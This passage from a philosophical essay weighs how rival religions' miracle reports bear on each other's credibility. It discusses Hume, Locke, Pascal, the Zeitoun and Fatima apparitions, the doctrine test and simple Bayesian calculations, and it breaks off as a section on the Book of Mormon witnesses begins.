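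I think Bradley wins this argument, at least for those three religions. But religions that disagree about Jesus can still agree that God exists and answers prayers, and a miracle may be evidence only for what they share. Polytheistic religions may disagree even less. Several of Hume's critics have pointed out that if a priest of Athena works a miracle, it makes stories about Apollo more believable, if anything.

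*Hume, Contrary Miracles, and Religion as We Find It* reads the argument as a claim about religions as they are. Part of belonging to a denomination is accepting some miracle stories, rejecting others and making up your own mind about the rest. Suppose there are 10,000 miracle stories in the world, and a church requires its members to believe 100 of them and leaves another 400 optional. Its most sceptical members then accept 1% of the stories, and its most credulous members accept 5%. Either way, they need to explain why the stories they accept are among the few that are true.

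On this reading, Hume chose his examples to suit his audience. Educated British Protestants believed the miracles in the Bible, but thought that miracles had stopped by about the year 600 and laughed at the later Catholic ones. Hume didn't have to prove those later stories false, because his readers already rejected them. A Jesuit would have been harder to persuade, since he believed many of the later miracles as well as the biblical ones.

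### Miracles that don't take sides

The philosopher Travis Dumsday imagines a Hindu mother who prays to the god Ganesha to cure her dying child, and a miracle does cure the child. A Christian can easily suppose that the Christian God took pity on them, much as Jerry kept his promise to his Protestant daughter. *Locke and Hume on competing miracles* (Rockwood, 2022) uses this example to argue that most miracles don't count against Christianity, even if they happened. The cure might make some religious view of the world more probable without making Hinduism probable.

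Evidence for one view can also support its rival. Rockwood borrows David Johnson's example of a lottery with 1,000 tickets, in which we learn that the winning number is between 201 and 210. Ticket 207 and ticket 209 can't both win, but the news raises the chance of each from 0.1% to 10%.

Rockwood thinks this changes once the evidence makes one hypothesis more likely than not, because the evidence then counts against every incompatible hypothesis. That isn't quite true. Suppose a clerk who glimpsed the draw says that the winner was 209 or 207, and we judge the chances to be 60% and 40%. Ticket 209 is now the probable winner, but the chance that 207 won has also risen, from 0.1% to 40%. Similarly, an atheist who became convinced that God raised Jesus might decide that Christianity was probably true and still find Lapide's Judaism much more credible than before.

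Two pieces of evidence that support opposite conclusions equally strongly can also combine to prove one of them. In an example from Howard Sobel, urn A contains a rough white marble, a smooth white one and a smooth green one, while urn B contains two rough green marbles and a smooth white one. Someone draws a marble from one of the urns. If we know only that it's white, it came from A with probability 2/3, and if we know only that it's rough, it came from B with probability 2/3. But if we know that it's both, it must have come from A, because B has no rough white marble.

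Hume needs a case more like a coin toss that we didn't see, where the reports cancel out because one witness says heads and an equally reliable one says tails. Whether two miracles resemble the marbles or the coin depends on what each religion would lead us to expect, so we have to look at actual miracles.

### The woman on the church roof

On the evening of 2 April 1968, some Muslim workers in Zeitoun, on the edge of Cairo, saw a glowing woman on the roof of St Mary's church. Šebelová, in *The Miraculous and Coptic Orthodox Christianity in Egypt*, recounts that one of them ran to call the fire brigade, fearing suicide, while others recognised the Virgin Mary. The apparition returned at irregular intervals for three years, and hundreds of thousands of Christians and Muslims came to see it. Witnesses described Mary blessing the crowds and walking across the domes, but Catholic World Report's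 *Our Lady of Zeitoun and Christianity in Egypt* (2017) notes that she never spoke.

Some visitors saw much less. Cynthia Nelson, an anthropologist who went several times, saw flashes of light and a vague glowing shape, but nothing she could call the Virgin Mary, according to the University of Dayton's *Mary in Zeitoun* (2024). Two sociologists suggested that religious background and expectation led people to see Mary in mysterious lights. But if Mary did appear, which church should that favour?

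St Mary's belongs to the Coptic Orthodox Church, which has been separate from Rome since the fifth century. The Coptic pope endorsed the apparitions after about a month. Pope Paul VI left the verdict to him because they had happened at a Coptic church. But Marie de Nazareth's *Cairo (Zeitoun)* quotes Cardinal Stephanos I, the leader of the smaller Coptic Catholic Church, which is united with Rome, as saying that there was "no doubt about the reality of these apparitions".

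Ethan Muse, a Catholic apologist, also accepts them. In *A Clash of Titans*, Muse argues that Mary wanted to bring about conversions in Egypt and didn't endorse anything that distinguishes the Copts from Catholics, because she said nothing. Dustin Crummett, an Anglican philosopher arguing against him, points out that some of the converts joined the Coptic Church anyway. Muse replies that God may well work through a flawed church, but wouldn't stage a giant miracle expressly to convert people to a false one.

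Triablogue's *How much were the Zeitoun Marian apparitions associated with Coptic Christianity?* (2026) objects that the apparitions' silence didn't make them neutral toward Coptic Christianity. Whoever was behind them chose a Coptic church when many other places were available, came back to it for years, and bowed to the cross on its roof. People also identified the figure as Mary from nonverbal evidence, such as her clothes and gestures, so they can't consistently ignore the church she stood on.

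There is also a story that Mary appeared in a dream to the Copt who gave the land, asked him for a church and promised to return, in some versions after fifty years. If true, it would tie the apparitions much more closely to the Coptic Church. But Dumsday, who has written a book about Zeitoun, couldn't establish whether anyone had written the story down before 1968, so it deserves little weight for now.

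Triablogue's main point seems correct, though I doubt the location is strong evidence. Catholics and Copts both honour Mary and think she might appear to frightened Christians in Egypt. A Coptic church is the obvious place for her to appear if the Copts are right. It's a little odd if the Catholics are right, but she would have had few better places to find a crowd of Egyptian Christians. The apparitions are perhaps two or three times as likely on the Coptic view. That's enough to break an exact tie, but almost any other evidence could offset it.

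Zeitoun is more awkward for Catholics who rely on Fatima. McNabb and Blado argued that if Orthodoxy were true, Mary would have told people at Fatima to leave the Catholic Church. By the same reasoning, if Catholicism is true, she should have told somebody during three years in Cairo to join it. A Catholic can answer that Mary had other priorities in Egypt, but then an Orthodox Christian can say the same about Portugal. Mary's reported words at Fatima still matter, because explicit words are harder to explain away than a location.

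### The condition for breaking a tie

Call the two religions A and B, and let E be all the miracle reports on both sides. Then:

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

If religions A and B start out equally probable, miracle reports break the tie in favor of whichever religion makes them more probable. If the reports, however astonishing, are equally probable on both, the tie remains. Even a perfectly documented healing favors neither religion if both gods would have been equally likely to perform it.

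Suppose an undecided person gives religions A and B a 1% chance each of being true, and a 98% chance that neither is. A's miracle reports are 100 times as probable if A is true as if it's false, and B's are 90 times as probable if B is true as if it's false. Suppose also that the two sets of reports are independent and that the truth of one religion has no effect on the other's reports.

| | A true | B true | Neither |
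|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| After A's reports | 50.3% | 0.5% | 49.2% |
| After both sets of reports | 34.7% | 31.3% | 34.0% |

If she hears only A's side, she'll think A is a hundred times as probable as B. Once she has heard both, A leads by 10 to 9. She can't measure the strength of testimony that finely, so in practice she still has a tie. Even a weak historical objection to A, such as a discovery twice as likely if B is true as if A is, would put B ahead by 9 to 5. Without that objection, A's reports would still need a factor of 900 for A to lead by 10 to 1.

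Hume expected the two sets of reports to destroy each other, but in this example they don't. Each religion is still more than thirty times as probable as it was at the start, and the big loser is "neither". The reports say a lot about whether one of the two religions is true and almost nothing about which. (This assumes that the factors of 100 and 90 are still right once she knows about both sets of reports, which is doubtful.)

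A religion can get a high factor only if the testimony is good and the event points specifically to that religion. Rockwood imagines a trivial miracle witnessed by thousands of people and a spectacular one with almost no evidence, neither of which would be much use. If an event is only twice as likely on A as on B, even flawless film of it can't multiply the odds by more than 2. If the testimony favours the event by only 5 to 1, that testimony can't multiply the odds by more than 5, even if the event would prove A beyond doubt.

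### Locke and the greater power

John Locke considered rival miracles before Hume was born. In *A Discourse of Miracles*, written in about 1701, he notes that nobody knows the limits of what angels and demons can do, so we can't tell whether only God could have performed a particular wonder. Locke thinks we should instead ask which side has shown the greater power.

His model is Moses at Pharaoh's court. Moses produced serpents, blood and frogs, and so did Pharaoh's magicians. If it had ended there, Locke says, nobody could have told which of them God had sent. But Moses's serpent ate theirs, and then he produced lice, which they couldn't. God is stronger than any rival and too good to let an impostor outdo his messenger, so the greater sign must be on God's side. More signs also show more power. (Locke adds that no sign can support a message that conflicts with natural religion or morality.)

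Locke didn't expect us to need the rule often. He thought history gives a clear account of only three people who claimed to bring a law from the one true God: Moses, Jesus and Muhammad. He said that Muhammad claimed no miracles and that Moses and Jesus confirm each other. He dismissed Persian and Indian stories as too obscure or too obviously fabulous to consider, which two recent critics call "colonialist arrogance". His survey is certainly too quick, since many Muslims accept the later reports of Muhammad's miracles, and a Jew wouldn't agree that Jesus confirmed Moses.

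Locke claims that lesser miracles don't weaken a greater one at all. In his view, the magicians' tricks left Moses's authority as firm as ever. Rockwood explains this in terms of defeaters, which are reasons to stop relying on evidence that would otherwise justify a belief. For example, you might trust a witness until you learn that she has a grudge against the accused. Hume uses rival miracles as a defeater for Christian ones, and Rockwood reads Locke as offering a defeater for that defeater. If we knew in advance that the true religion would always have the strongest evidence, we could dismiss religion B's evidence as misleading once we found that religion A's was stronger.

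Rockwood extends Locke's rule to all the evidence for a religion, since a greater miracle matters only because it's better evidence. He also defends Locke against the charge of picking a rule that suits Christianity. The rule follows from what a good God would do, whichever religion is true, and Locke accepts that we should change religions if somebody performs greater miracles than Jesus and the apostles did.

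The logic is sound, and it would make a factor of 100 against 90 decisive, but only if she were sure which factor was larger. If she is only 55% sure that A's evidence is stronger, Locke's guarantee can make her only 55% confident in A. She might also doubt the guarantee. Suppose she knows that A's evidence is stronger but is only 50% sure that God would arrange things this way, and thinks that otherwise either religion was equally likely to have the stronger evidence. The odds for A are then 3 to 1.

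These figures assume that either A or B is true. Rockwood sets aside the possibility that both are false because he takes for granted that the miracles of Jesus are good evidence for Christianity. Our undecided person can't set it aside. If neither religion comes from God, one will probably still have better miracle stories, and a person who follows Locke's rule will wrongly conclude that this religion comes from God.

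It's also unclear when God has to provide the better evidence. An Egyptian who left the court after the frogs could not have told Moses from the magicians. Rockwood suggests that God would preserve the evidence for later generations. Perhaps he would, but people have to choose using the evidence that has reached them so far.

### What the rivals' reports show about your own

Bradley imagines that you have bet on a horse because you heard the race was fixed in its favour. Then you find that the backers of each other horse have heard the same about theirs. You now know that tips like this are usually wrong, even though you have learned nothing new about your own informant.

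The same discovery can show that the factor of 100 is far too high. That factor could come from assuming that a true religion would certainly have reports this good and that a false one would have them only 1% of the time. If ten incompatible religions all have them, at least nine must be false. With the 1% figure, the chance that nine false religions would all independently have such good reports is one in a billion billion. A far better estimate is that false religions nearly always have them. The factor then falls to about 1, and the reports no longer favour any religion. If only one of the nine false religions had comparable reports, the factor might still be about 9.

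Bradley concludes that all the religions are probably false, partly because the believers in any one of them are outnumbered by everyone else. But the number of believers doesn't measure how good their evidence is. The rivals' reports also need not be mistaken. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, believed that spirits fond of Catholicism produced the apparitions of Mary. The Jesuit François Annat accepted that a cure had occurred among the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement the Church had condemned, and decided that God was trying to show them their error. On either view, the witnesses were right about what happened, but the event didn't reliably indicate which religion is true.

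The calculation depends on which reports we group together. Triablogue's *Problems With Roman Catholic Apparitions Of Mary* (2026) treats Zeitoun as a precedent for Fatima, since both had large crowds, healings and conversions. A Catholic will want a narrower group. Hume's early critics did the same for the Bible by separating testimony that served to found a religion from other testimony, or honest witnesses from those with something to gain. Thomas Rutherforth, another early critic, warned his fellow Protestants against any argument that would discredit all Catholic miracles at once, because it might discredit Christianity too, and told them to refute the Catholic miracles one by one.

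Drawing such lines is reasonable if there's a reason for them besides the wish to keep one's own miracles. We don't distrust astronomers because astrologers are unreliable. But a believer who demands sworn statements from other religions and accepts anonymous stories from her own rules out rival miracles only by holding them to a stricter standard.

Believers also reply that false copies don't disprove an original, just as forged banknotes are no evidence that real money doesn't exist. Wesley Center Online lists warnings in Deuteronomy, Matthew's Gospel and Paul's letters about false teachers who perform signs and wonders. Rival marvels are therefore no great surprise if Christianity is true, and their mere existence is little evidence against it.

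Someone who knows that most banknotes are forged should check each one more carefully, and the same applies to miracle stories. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 miracle stories is genuine, and that the genuine story is sure to pass a certain test. If one false story in 100 also passes, about ten false stories will pass along with the genuine one, so a story that passes has only a one in eleven chance of being genuine. If only one false story in 10,000 passes, the chance is about 91%. The plague of lice in Exodus would have been a test of this better kind, provided that Pharaoh's magicians really couldn't copy it. The honesty of witnesses is a much weaker test, because every large religion has had honest people who were sure of what they saw.

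## Judging a miracle by the doctrine it supports

People have long judged miracles by what the miracle-worker teaches as well as by the quality of the witnesses. Under the doctrine test, you shouldn't accept a miracle as a sign from God if it supports a teaching you know to be false. The test comes from religious believers rather than sceptics, and they have mostly used it against other religions.

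In Deuteronomy 13, Moses imagines a prophet whose announced sign comes true and who then invites the Israelites to follow other gods. Moses tells them not to listen and to put the prophet to death, but he doesn't call the sign a trick. He says God is testing whether they love him. So the Israelites can accept the event claim and still reject the religion claim. But if God sometimes lets false prophets produce real signs, a real sign is weaker evidence for a true prophet.

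The apostle Paul gave a similar rule to the churches he had founded in Galatia, in what is now Turkey, after rival missionaries told his converts to be circumcised. In Galatians 1:8, he curses anyone who preaches a different gospel, even if it is Paul himself or an angel from heaven. He thinks the Galatians already know enough to reject even an angel's message. Two chapters later, however, he reminds them of the miracles God had worked among them, which had helped to confirm the gospel he now wanted them to use as a test.

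In a story from the Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and debate, Rabbi Eliezer insists against all his colleagues that the oven of Akhnai, made of separate rings with sand between them, can't become ritually impure. When his arguments fail, he calls for miracles. A carob tree moves a hundred cubits, a stream flows backwards, and the walls of the study house start to fall. His colleagues answer that a carob tree proves nothing. Then a voice from heaven announces that Eliezer is right, and Rabbi Joshua replies by quoting Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven." God has already given the law, which requires them to follow the majority. The prophet Elijah later reports that God laughed and admitted that his children had defeated him.

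The rabbis in this story think miracles are the wrong kind of evidence for a legal question. Nobody doubts the miracles, and the rabbis don't claim to know that Eliezer's ruling is false. A modern court may similarly follow a statute's text even though the politician who drafted it says he meant something else. This is a reasonable way to run a legal system, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether God gave the law.

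### Maimonides and Locke on signs

Maimonides says in the *Mishneh Torah*, his code of Jewish law, that the Israelites believed Moses because at Sinai they saw the fire and heard the voice speaking to him, not because of his signs. He thinks anyone who believes because of signs will always have some doubt, since sorcery might have produced the signs. He says Moses performed wonders because people needed them, such as bringing down manna when they were hungry.

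A later prophet can't overturn the law of Moses by performing greater wonders, because belief in that law never depended on wonders. Maimonides compares such a prophet to two witnesses who tell a man that something he saw with his own eyes didn't happen, which leads the man to conclude that the witnesses are false.

Maimonides's argument is convincing for people who stood at Sinai. Everyone since has had to rely on testimony about it, so for them Sinai is another reported miracle. If our undecided person doubts that testimony, she can't use Sinai to dismiss the later prophet.

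Locke's version doesn't depend on any particular revelation. He thought the greater miracle shows who comes from God, but he refused to credit any miracle offered in support of a message that dishonours the one true God or conflicts with morality. He argued that God gave us reason and that we need it to distinguish revelation from imposture. If God used miracles to support something that reason clearly rejects, he would destroy our only means of recognising his messages.

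In the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke adds that a supposed revelation can't make us believe that one body is in two distant places at once. To believe it, we would have to be sure that the message came from God and that we had understood it correctly, and we can't be as sure of either as we are that the claim is false. This argument is strong against plain contradictions but weaker on moral questions, where people often feel certain and still disagree.

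### A thorn and a tomb

The test caused particular trouble in France, where both sides were Catholic and accepted miracles. In 1656 Marguerite Périer, a niece of the mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal, had an infected opening near her eye, with a swelling the size of a hazelnut. *Hume and Catholic Miracles* recounts that she recovered after pressing a thorn said to be from Jesus's crown against it at Port-Royal, the convent at the centre of the Jansenist movement. The queen mother, who disliked the Jansenists, sent her physician to investigate. He came back convinced, and for a while she stopped harassing the convent.

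Pascal took the cure as a starting point for thinking about miracles in general. In *Pascal*, Zucal (2023) describes him as an experimental thinker who looked for confirmation of the event. In his notes for the *Pensées*, Pascal wrote that miracles allow us to judge doctrine and doctrine allows us to judge miracles. His example of judging doctrine by miracles, in the notes reproduced in A Puritan's Mind's *Section 13*, is Nicodemus, who tells Jesus in John's Gospel that nobody could do such signs unless God were with him. But Pascal also saw a danger in judging miracles by doctrine, because if doctrine governs miracles, "then miracles are useless for doctrine".

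Pascal's solution was to let miracles decide only when it's unclear who is in error. If a group has openly broken away from the Church, he thought the break was a clearer sign of error than any miracle could be of truth, so we can ignore the miracle. This rule suited Pascal, who sided with the Jansenists. They said they were loyal Catholics whom the pope had misunderstood, so on their account there was no open break, and the miracle of the thorn counted in their favour. Protestants can't use the rule, because they don't think separation from Rome is a sign of error.

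Seventy years later the Jansenists had many more reported cures. François de Pâris, a Jansenist deacon whom English writers call the Abbé Paris, died in 1727, and sick people began reporting recoveries at his tomb. By then the pope had condemned 101 Jansenist propositions. A sympathetic archbishop collected evidence for the cures, and according to Hume, neither his hostile successor nor the head of the Paris police could refute them. Some worshippers also had violent convulsions at the tomb, and the king eventually closed the churchyard.

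Critics used both facts against the cures. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert argued that the convulsions and the cures must have the same source, and that sensible Jansenists attributed the convulsions to imposture or the devil. The English politician George Lyttelton asked why God would let a wall stop him. Hume replied on the Jansenists' behalf that God hadn't knocked down the walls of every city as he did at Jericho, or freed every apostle from prison. That seems a fair answer to Lyttelton, who believed the Bible's stories. D'Alembert's argument is better, since frenzied crowds are more likely to report cures that didn't happen, but it gives us little reason to doubt any cure that a doctor examined carefully.

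The Jansenists' Catholic opponents couldn't say that human testimony is never enough to establish a miracle, because that would count against the Bible. Hume says they were "obliged to say" that witchcraft and the devil had produced the cures.

### Blaming the devil

Protestants had used the same explanation against Catholics. Martin Luther wrote that even if a miracle supported the pope's power over secular rulers, Christians should regard it as the devil's work. John Calvin called the miracles Catholics offered against him delusions of Satan, because they led people away from the true worship of God. Catholics today can use the same explanation against Protestants. OnePeterFive, a Catholic publication, argues that God can't confirm error, so wonders outside Catholicism must be natural events, frauds or demonic deceptions. Triablogue argues that the figure at Zeitoun didn't behave as Mary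 would, and that a lower kind of being was probably responsible.

The Jansenists pointed out that Jesus's opponents had also accused him of working with demons. In Luke's Gospel, Jesus answers that a kingdom divided against itself can't stand, so Satan would hardly drive out his own demons. From this, an anonymous defender of the Paris cures concluded that a healing needs no further defence if it contains nothing unworthy of God, and that anyone who blames Satan has to prove it.

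Judging a miracle by the doctrine it supports is reasonable if you already believe in both God and Satan. But a clever demon might cure a few people in order to mislead thousands. This reply, however, could be made about almost any event. If a demon might heal the sick, encourage prayer and make people kinder, then nothing we observe can count much for or against demons. Someone who blames a demon for a particular marvel needs a reason to expect a demon to do that specific thing.

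The cures at the tomb show how much the verdict on a miracle depends on prior beliefs. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, had assumed the cures were legends. In 1750 he read the main account of them and wrote that he couldn't deny the facts "without invalidating all human testimony". But he thought admitting them would do "just the reverse" of establishing Catholicism, because the Abbé had opposed the pope's condemnation. The Jansenists thought God was defending them, their opponents suspected the devil, and Hume thought nothing miraculous had happened.

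### How Hume used the test against the Bible

Hume opens his essay with an argument his Protestant readers already liked. It came from John Tillotson, a late seventeenth-century Archbishop of Canterbury, who used it against transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ during the Eucharist. Pomona College's *Background on Miracles* (2010) traces the argument to Tillotson's sermon on the hazard of being saved in the Church of Rome.

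The University of Western Ontario's *Hume on Miracles* sets out the steps of the argument. Scripture has its authority because the apostles saw Christ's miracles. We know what they saw only through reports that others handed down, so this evidence is weaker than that of our own senses. Our senses tell us that the bread is still bread, so we should trust them over any scripture or tradition that says otherwise. The Last Supper makes the argument even stronger, because if the apostles' eyes could deceive them about the bread in front of them, it's hard to see why we should trust what they saw of the miracles.

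Hume calls this argument against transubstantiation concise, elegant and strong, but it has a serious weakness. The doctrine says that the underlying substance changes while everything we can see and taste stays the same. If the doctrine is true, the bread will certainly still look like bread, so its appearance isn't evidence against the doctrine. A stronger objection is that we have too little reason to believe in an undetectable change.

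Hume wanted a more general argument with the same structure. *Hume and Catholic Miracles* reports that British hostility to Catholicism reached its eighteenth-century peak after a rebellion in 1745 that aimed to restore a Catholic king. Hume's essay came out in 1748, so he could count on his readers to disbelieve the Paris cures, and he praised the witnesses as highly as he could. In later editions he added the cure of Pascal's niece, which Pascal and the playwright Racine had vouched for.

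*Hume and Catholic Miracles* reconstructs the argument as follows. We should proportion belief to evidence, and the evidence for the Jansenist miracles is stronger than the evidence for the biblical ones. So if we shouldn't believe in the Jansenist miracles, we shouldn't believe in the biblical ones either. Protestants already accept that we shouldn't believe in the Jansenist miracles, so they should accept the same about the biblical ones.

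However, the strength of the testimony is only part of the evidence. Suppose the testimony favours the Paris cures by a factor of 10,000 and the miracles of Jesus by a factor of 1,000. A Protestant might put the prior odds at a million to one against God's healing people at a Jansenist tomb, but 100 to 1 against his working miracles through Jesus. By proportioning her belief to the evidence, as Hume asked, she would end up at 100 to 1 against the cures and 10 to 1 in favour of Jesus's miracles.

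Hume's argument works better against readers who reject the cures because they conflict with how nature behaves, and he seems to have had such readers in mind. Marguerite Thibault said the tomb had cured her of swelling and paralysis. A physician named Silva objected that her leg would have wasted away more if she had really been paralysed, and Hume says Silva "reasoned, like a man of sense". A Protestant who agrees with Silva for that reason has to explain why physiology should count for less against miracles in first-century Palestine.

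She can avoid this by relying on the doctrine test, but then she needs grounds for the 100 to 1 that don't come from the miracles of Jesus. If those miracles are her only reason to think God would work through Jesus, she has counted them twice.

### When the teaching seems wicked

Morality is one way to judge a doctrine without relying on miracles. In Genesis, God orders Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. The philosopher Immanuel Kant wrote in 1798 that Abraham should have answered that he was certain he ought not to kill his good son, but was not, and could never be, certain that the voice was God's.

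People have made a similar argument about hell. Many Christians and Muslims have taught that God will punish some people forever. David Lewis, an atheist philosopher, argued in "Divine Evil" (2007) that a God who did this would do worse evil than all human wrongdoers together. Suppose our undecided person agrees that no good God would impose eternal torment. Then she must think a religion is false if it teaches that a perfectly good God imposes it, however many marvels the religion has.

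But she should still ask how sure she is. Suppose she is 99.9% sure that a good God wouldn't impose eternal torment, and gives the religion one chance in ten if she is wrong about this. The religion then starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Reports of a marvel that are 100 times as likely if the religion is true as if it is false would raise that probability to only about 1%. Her confidence in her moral view should also fall, from 99.9% to about 98.9%, because the reports are evidence that she was wrong about hell. If the reports were 10,000 times as likely, the religion and her moral view would each have a probability of about 50%.

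So a moral conviction can outweigh a very impressive marvel, but evidence can still overturn it. She has to compare the chance that she's wrong about hell and this religion is true with the chance that these particular reports would have turned up anyway. Being surer about hell than about the witnesses' general reliability isn't enough, because, as Millican's lottery showed, a report from a newspaper with a 1% error rate can be believable even when the odds against what it reports are much longer than 100 to 1.

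The 99.9% figure is also hard to defend. Slave owners were often certain that they were doing nothing wrong, and plenty of thoughtful people have believed that hell is just. Two traditional defenses of hell are that offending an infinite God deserves an infinite punishment and that the damned freely choose to stay away from God. If she thinks that convictions as firm as hers are wrong one time in fifty, she should be only 98% sure. The religion's probability then starts at 1 in 500, and the marvel with a factor of 100 raises it to about 17%.

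Most people who think eternal punishment is just belong to religions that teach it. If they accept it because they trust the revelation, their agreement isn't much independent evidence that such punishment is just. The view would have stronger support if many people outside those religions had reached it by thinking about punishment.

The religion may also have a gentler version. Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, hoped that God would eventually restore everyone, and some Christians still hold this view. The moral objection does not apply to their version of Christianity, so a marvel might make it more probable. It is harder for a marvel to support this version if the accompanying message includes hell, as it does in the later accounts of Fatima.

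### The rope and the nettles

In a debate on Fatima, the Anglican Sean Luke argued that the apparition was a demon. *A SLAM DUNK Debate For Catholics (Fatima DEBATE REVIEW)* (Heschmeyer, 2026) describes the exchange from a Catholic point of view. The three children who reported seeing Mary sometimes tied a rope painfully around their waists or hit their legs with nettles, as sacrifices for sinners. Luke said that a father who told his children this was good would be wicked, and asked why an apparition could say it. *A Clash of Titans* quotes a memoir by Lucia, the oldest child, in which Mary says that God is pleased with their sacrifices but doesn't want them to sleep with the rope on.

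Heschmeyer replies that the children chose these penances themselves, that fasting is more dangerous, and that Luke's argument works only for people who share his revulsion. When a viewer argued that Fatima must be demonic because a loving God wouldn't send anyone to hell, Heschmeyer took it as an example of how weak such appeals are.

Heschmeyer is right that this makes for a frustrating debate, but someone deciding what to believe doesn't have to persuade him. If she has thought carefully about cruelty to children and still finds the message wicked, she has a reason to doubt it. His disagreement and his point about fasting each give her some reason to be less sure, but neither requires her to ignore what she thinks.

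### How well can we predict God?

A more general reply is that we're bad at guessing what God would do. Larry Shapiro writes that "God's intentions, desires, habits, and so on are simply not available to us". The review *The Why & Frequency Of Miracles* disputes this on the grounds that Jesus may have been God, in which case his life told us a good deal about God's intentions. That may be so, but someone still deciding whether Christianity is true can't assume that Jesus was God.

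Ethan Muse appealed to the same difficulty in his debate with Dustin Crummett, reported in *A Clash of Titans*. When Crummett said that some of Mary's reported behaviour was bizarre, Muse answered that he wouldn't have predicted most of what God does in the Bible either. Crummett replied that if God is so hard to predict, Muse can't be confident that God would have kept Lucia from garbling the message.

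The essay's writer suggests that the best possible apparition might consist of cryptic poetry and random bird sounds, since small events have enormous consequences that only God could foresee. The writer therefore counts Fatima's conventional message against it. This is ingenious, but a God who wants people to understand him has an obvious reason to send a message they can understand.

Ignorance about God weakens the case for a miracle as well as the case against it. If we have no idea what God would do, we have no basis for saying that a religion's God was more likely than anything else to produce a marvel.

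You can know what someone wouldn't do, though, without being able to predict what they will do. You may not know what a kind friend will give you for your birthday, but you can be confident that she won't poison your dog. The objection to hell relies on the same kind of confidence. A believer can reply that a good God already permits earthquakes and childhood cancer, which many people would also have ruled out in advance. That gives anyone who already believes in a good God a reason to be cautious about ruling out hell. But suffering that ends might serve some later purpose, and it's much harder to think of a purpose for suffering that never ends.

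### Does the test go round in a circle?

Pascal worried that if we accept only miracles that agree with our doctrine, we can never learn from a miracle that our doctrine is wrong. Luke seems to run this risk. According to Heschmeyer, Luke rejected Fatima partly because its theology of sacrifice contradicts his reading of the biblical letter to the Hebrews, but was willing to take seriously a 2017 Eucharistic marvel at an Anglican church in Arkansas. Heschmeyer thinks the photograph of the marvel plainly shows a reflection.

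The best answer is that the test may use only beliefs supported independently of the miracle and the religion it is offered for. If a letter signed by your sister asks you to poison her dog, you know her well enough to conclude that somebody else wrote it. If a letter says she is moving to Lisbon, you may well believe it, even though nothing you knew about her suggested Lisbon. In the same way, a person can use independently supported beliefs to reject a miracle that supports cruelty, and still learn from another miracle that God is three persons, or that Muhammad was a prophet.

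Independence is a matter of degree. A Protestant might believe Hebrews because she thinks Jesus rose from the dead, and then use Hebrews to reject Fatima. Her argument isn't circular, because her evidence for the resurrection doesn't come from Fatima. But on those grounds she can't be surer of Hebrews than she is of the resurrection and of every step from it to her reading of the letter. She is weighing one miracle against another, and if the evidence for Fatima is much better, she may have to change her mind about Hebrews.

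Someone who applies the doctrine test also has to count the miracle as evidence before deciding whether she still knows that the doctrine is false, because new evidence can take away knowledge. I may know today that my car is in the garage, but if three neighbours tell me tomorrow that they saw it being towed, I no longer know it. This answers a puzzle that Gilbert Harman's *Thought* (1973) credits to Saul Kripke. The puzzle is that if I know something is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, so it seems that I can decide now to ignore all such evidence.

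### Muse's principle

Muse thinks the doctrine test is backwards. In the debate with Luke, he argued that a true miracle must be identifiable without first assuming the revelation it confirms, because otherwise miracles couldn't confirm any revelation. He compared Luke to the Pharisees, who rejected Jesus because his teaching contradicted their understanding of scripture. In John's Gospel, Jesus tells his opponents to believe his works even if they don't believe him.

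Muse offers several marks of a true miracle. Someone may announce it beforehand in the name of God the creator, or show knowledge of the future that nobody could have worked out. It may be a healing beyond the power of demons, such as giving sight to the blind. The people involved should also have unusually good moral character, since Jesus said that a good tree bears good fruit. These marks rest on the belief that God wouldn't let anyone use his name to deceive people who reason well and can't detect the error.

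The principle seems right as an objection to someone who rejects every miracle outside her own religion. But it doesn't rule out the more careful version of the doctrine test, and Muse's own marks rely on something similar. You can't recognise a good tree without some idea of what goodness is. If someone may use her moral beliefs to decide that the children of Fatima were holy, she may also use them to decide that the message was cruel. Muse's confidence that God wouldn't deceive us is a prior belief about God's character. Any view about what demons can't do is also a prior belief, and someone who doesn't already trust the Bible has little evidence for it.

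Part of Luke's argument also holds up. Catholics accept Hebrews as scripture, so if Fatima contradicted it, Catholicism would be inconsistent, and you wouldn't have to be Protestant to see that. But whether Fatima contradicts Hebrews depends on how you read Hebrews, and Catholics read it differently.

In 2026 one of Muse's critics argued that the principle conflicts with Muse's explanation of why God doesn't make himself more obvious. Muse had defended relics in the Italian town of Lanciano, where, according to tradition, bread and wine turned visibly into flesh and blood. The relics are in poor condition, and Muse suggested that God preserved them well enough to convince honest people but left obstinate sceptics a pretext for doubt. The critic concludes that, on this view, God limits the strength of the evidence for Catholicism. Yet Muse's principle requires evidence strong enough to show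 that the Catholic God was responsible. If that takes stronger evidence than God allows, Muse's case fails. If it doesn't, Muse needs to identify the range between the strength required and the limit God sets, and show that his evidence falls within it.

The first half of this objection draws its conclusion too quickly. A pretext can be a bad reason, and evidence that convinces a fair jury often fails to convince one stubborn juror. An honest person who starts at even odds might need a likelihood ratio of only 100 to be convinced, while an obstinate one might keep finding excuses until the ratio reached a million.

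The critic also says that evidence above God's limit would count against Catholicism as Muse understands it, since Muse's God isn't supposed to provide such evidence. This doesn't follow. Suppose that, because of the limit, such evidence had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing if Catholicism is true, but a 1 in a million chance if it's false. The evidence would still favour Catholicism by 1,000 to 1.

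The second half is more serious, because Muse wants to persuade people who start out very sceptical, and *A Clash of Titans* says he considers Catholicism provable. How much evidence an honest person needs depends on what else she knows. Suppose she would be at even odds on Catholicism, except that a moral and historical case against it lowers those odds by a factor of a million. If God limits the evidence from miracles to a factor of 10,000, she is still at 100 to 1 against. She would then be right to doubt, and Muse couldn't blame her doubt on obstinacy.

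## Historical evidence against a religion: the Book of Mormon witnesses

Moral objections to a religion are hard to settle because many believers don't share the convictions behind them. Historical objections can be easier to settle, since an archaeologist or a geneticist with no interest in the religion can sometimes check them. The Book of Mormon is a good case for weighing historical objections against testimony, because it includes the names of eleven men who said they had seen the gold plates it came from.

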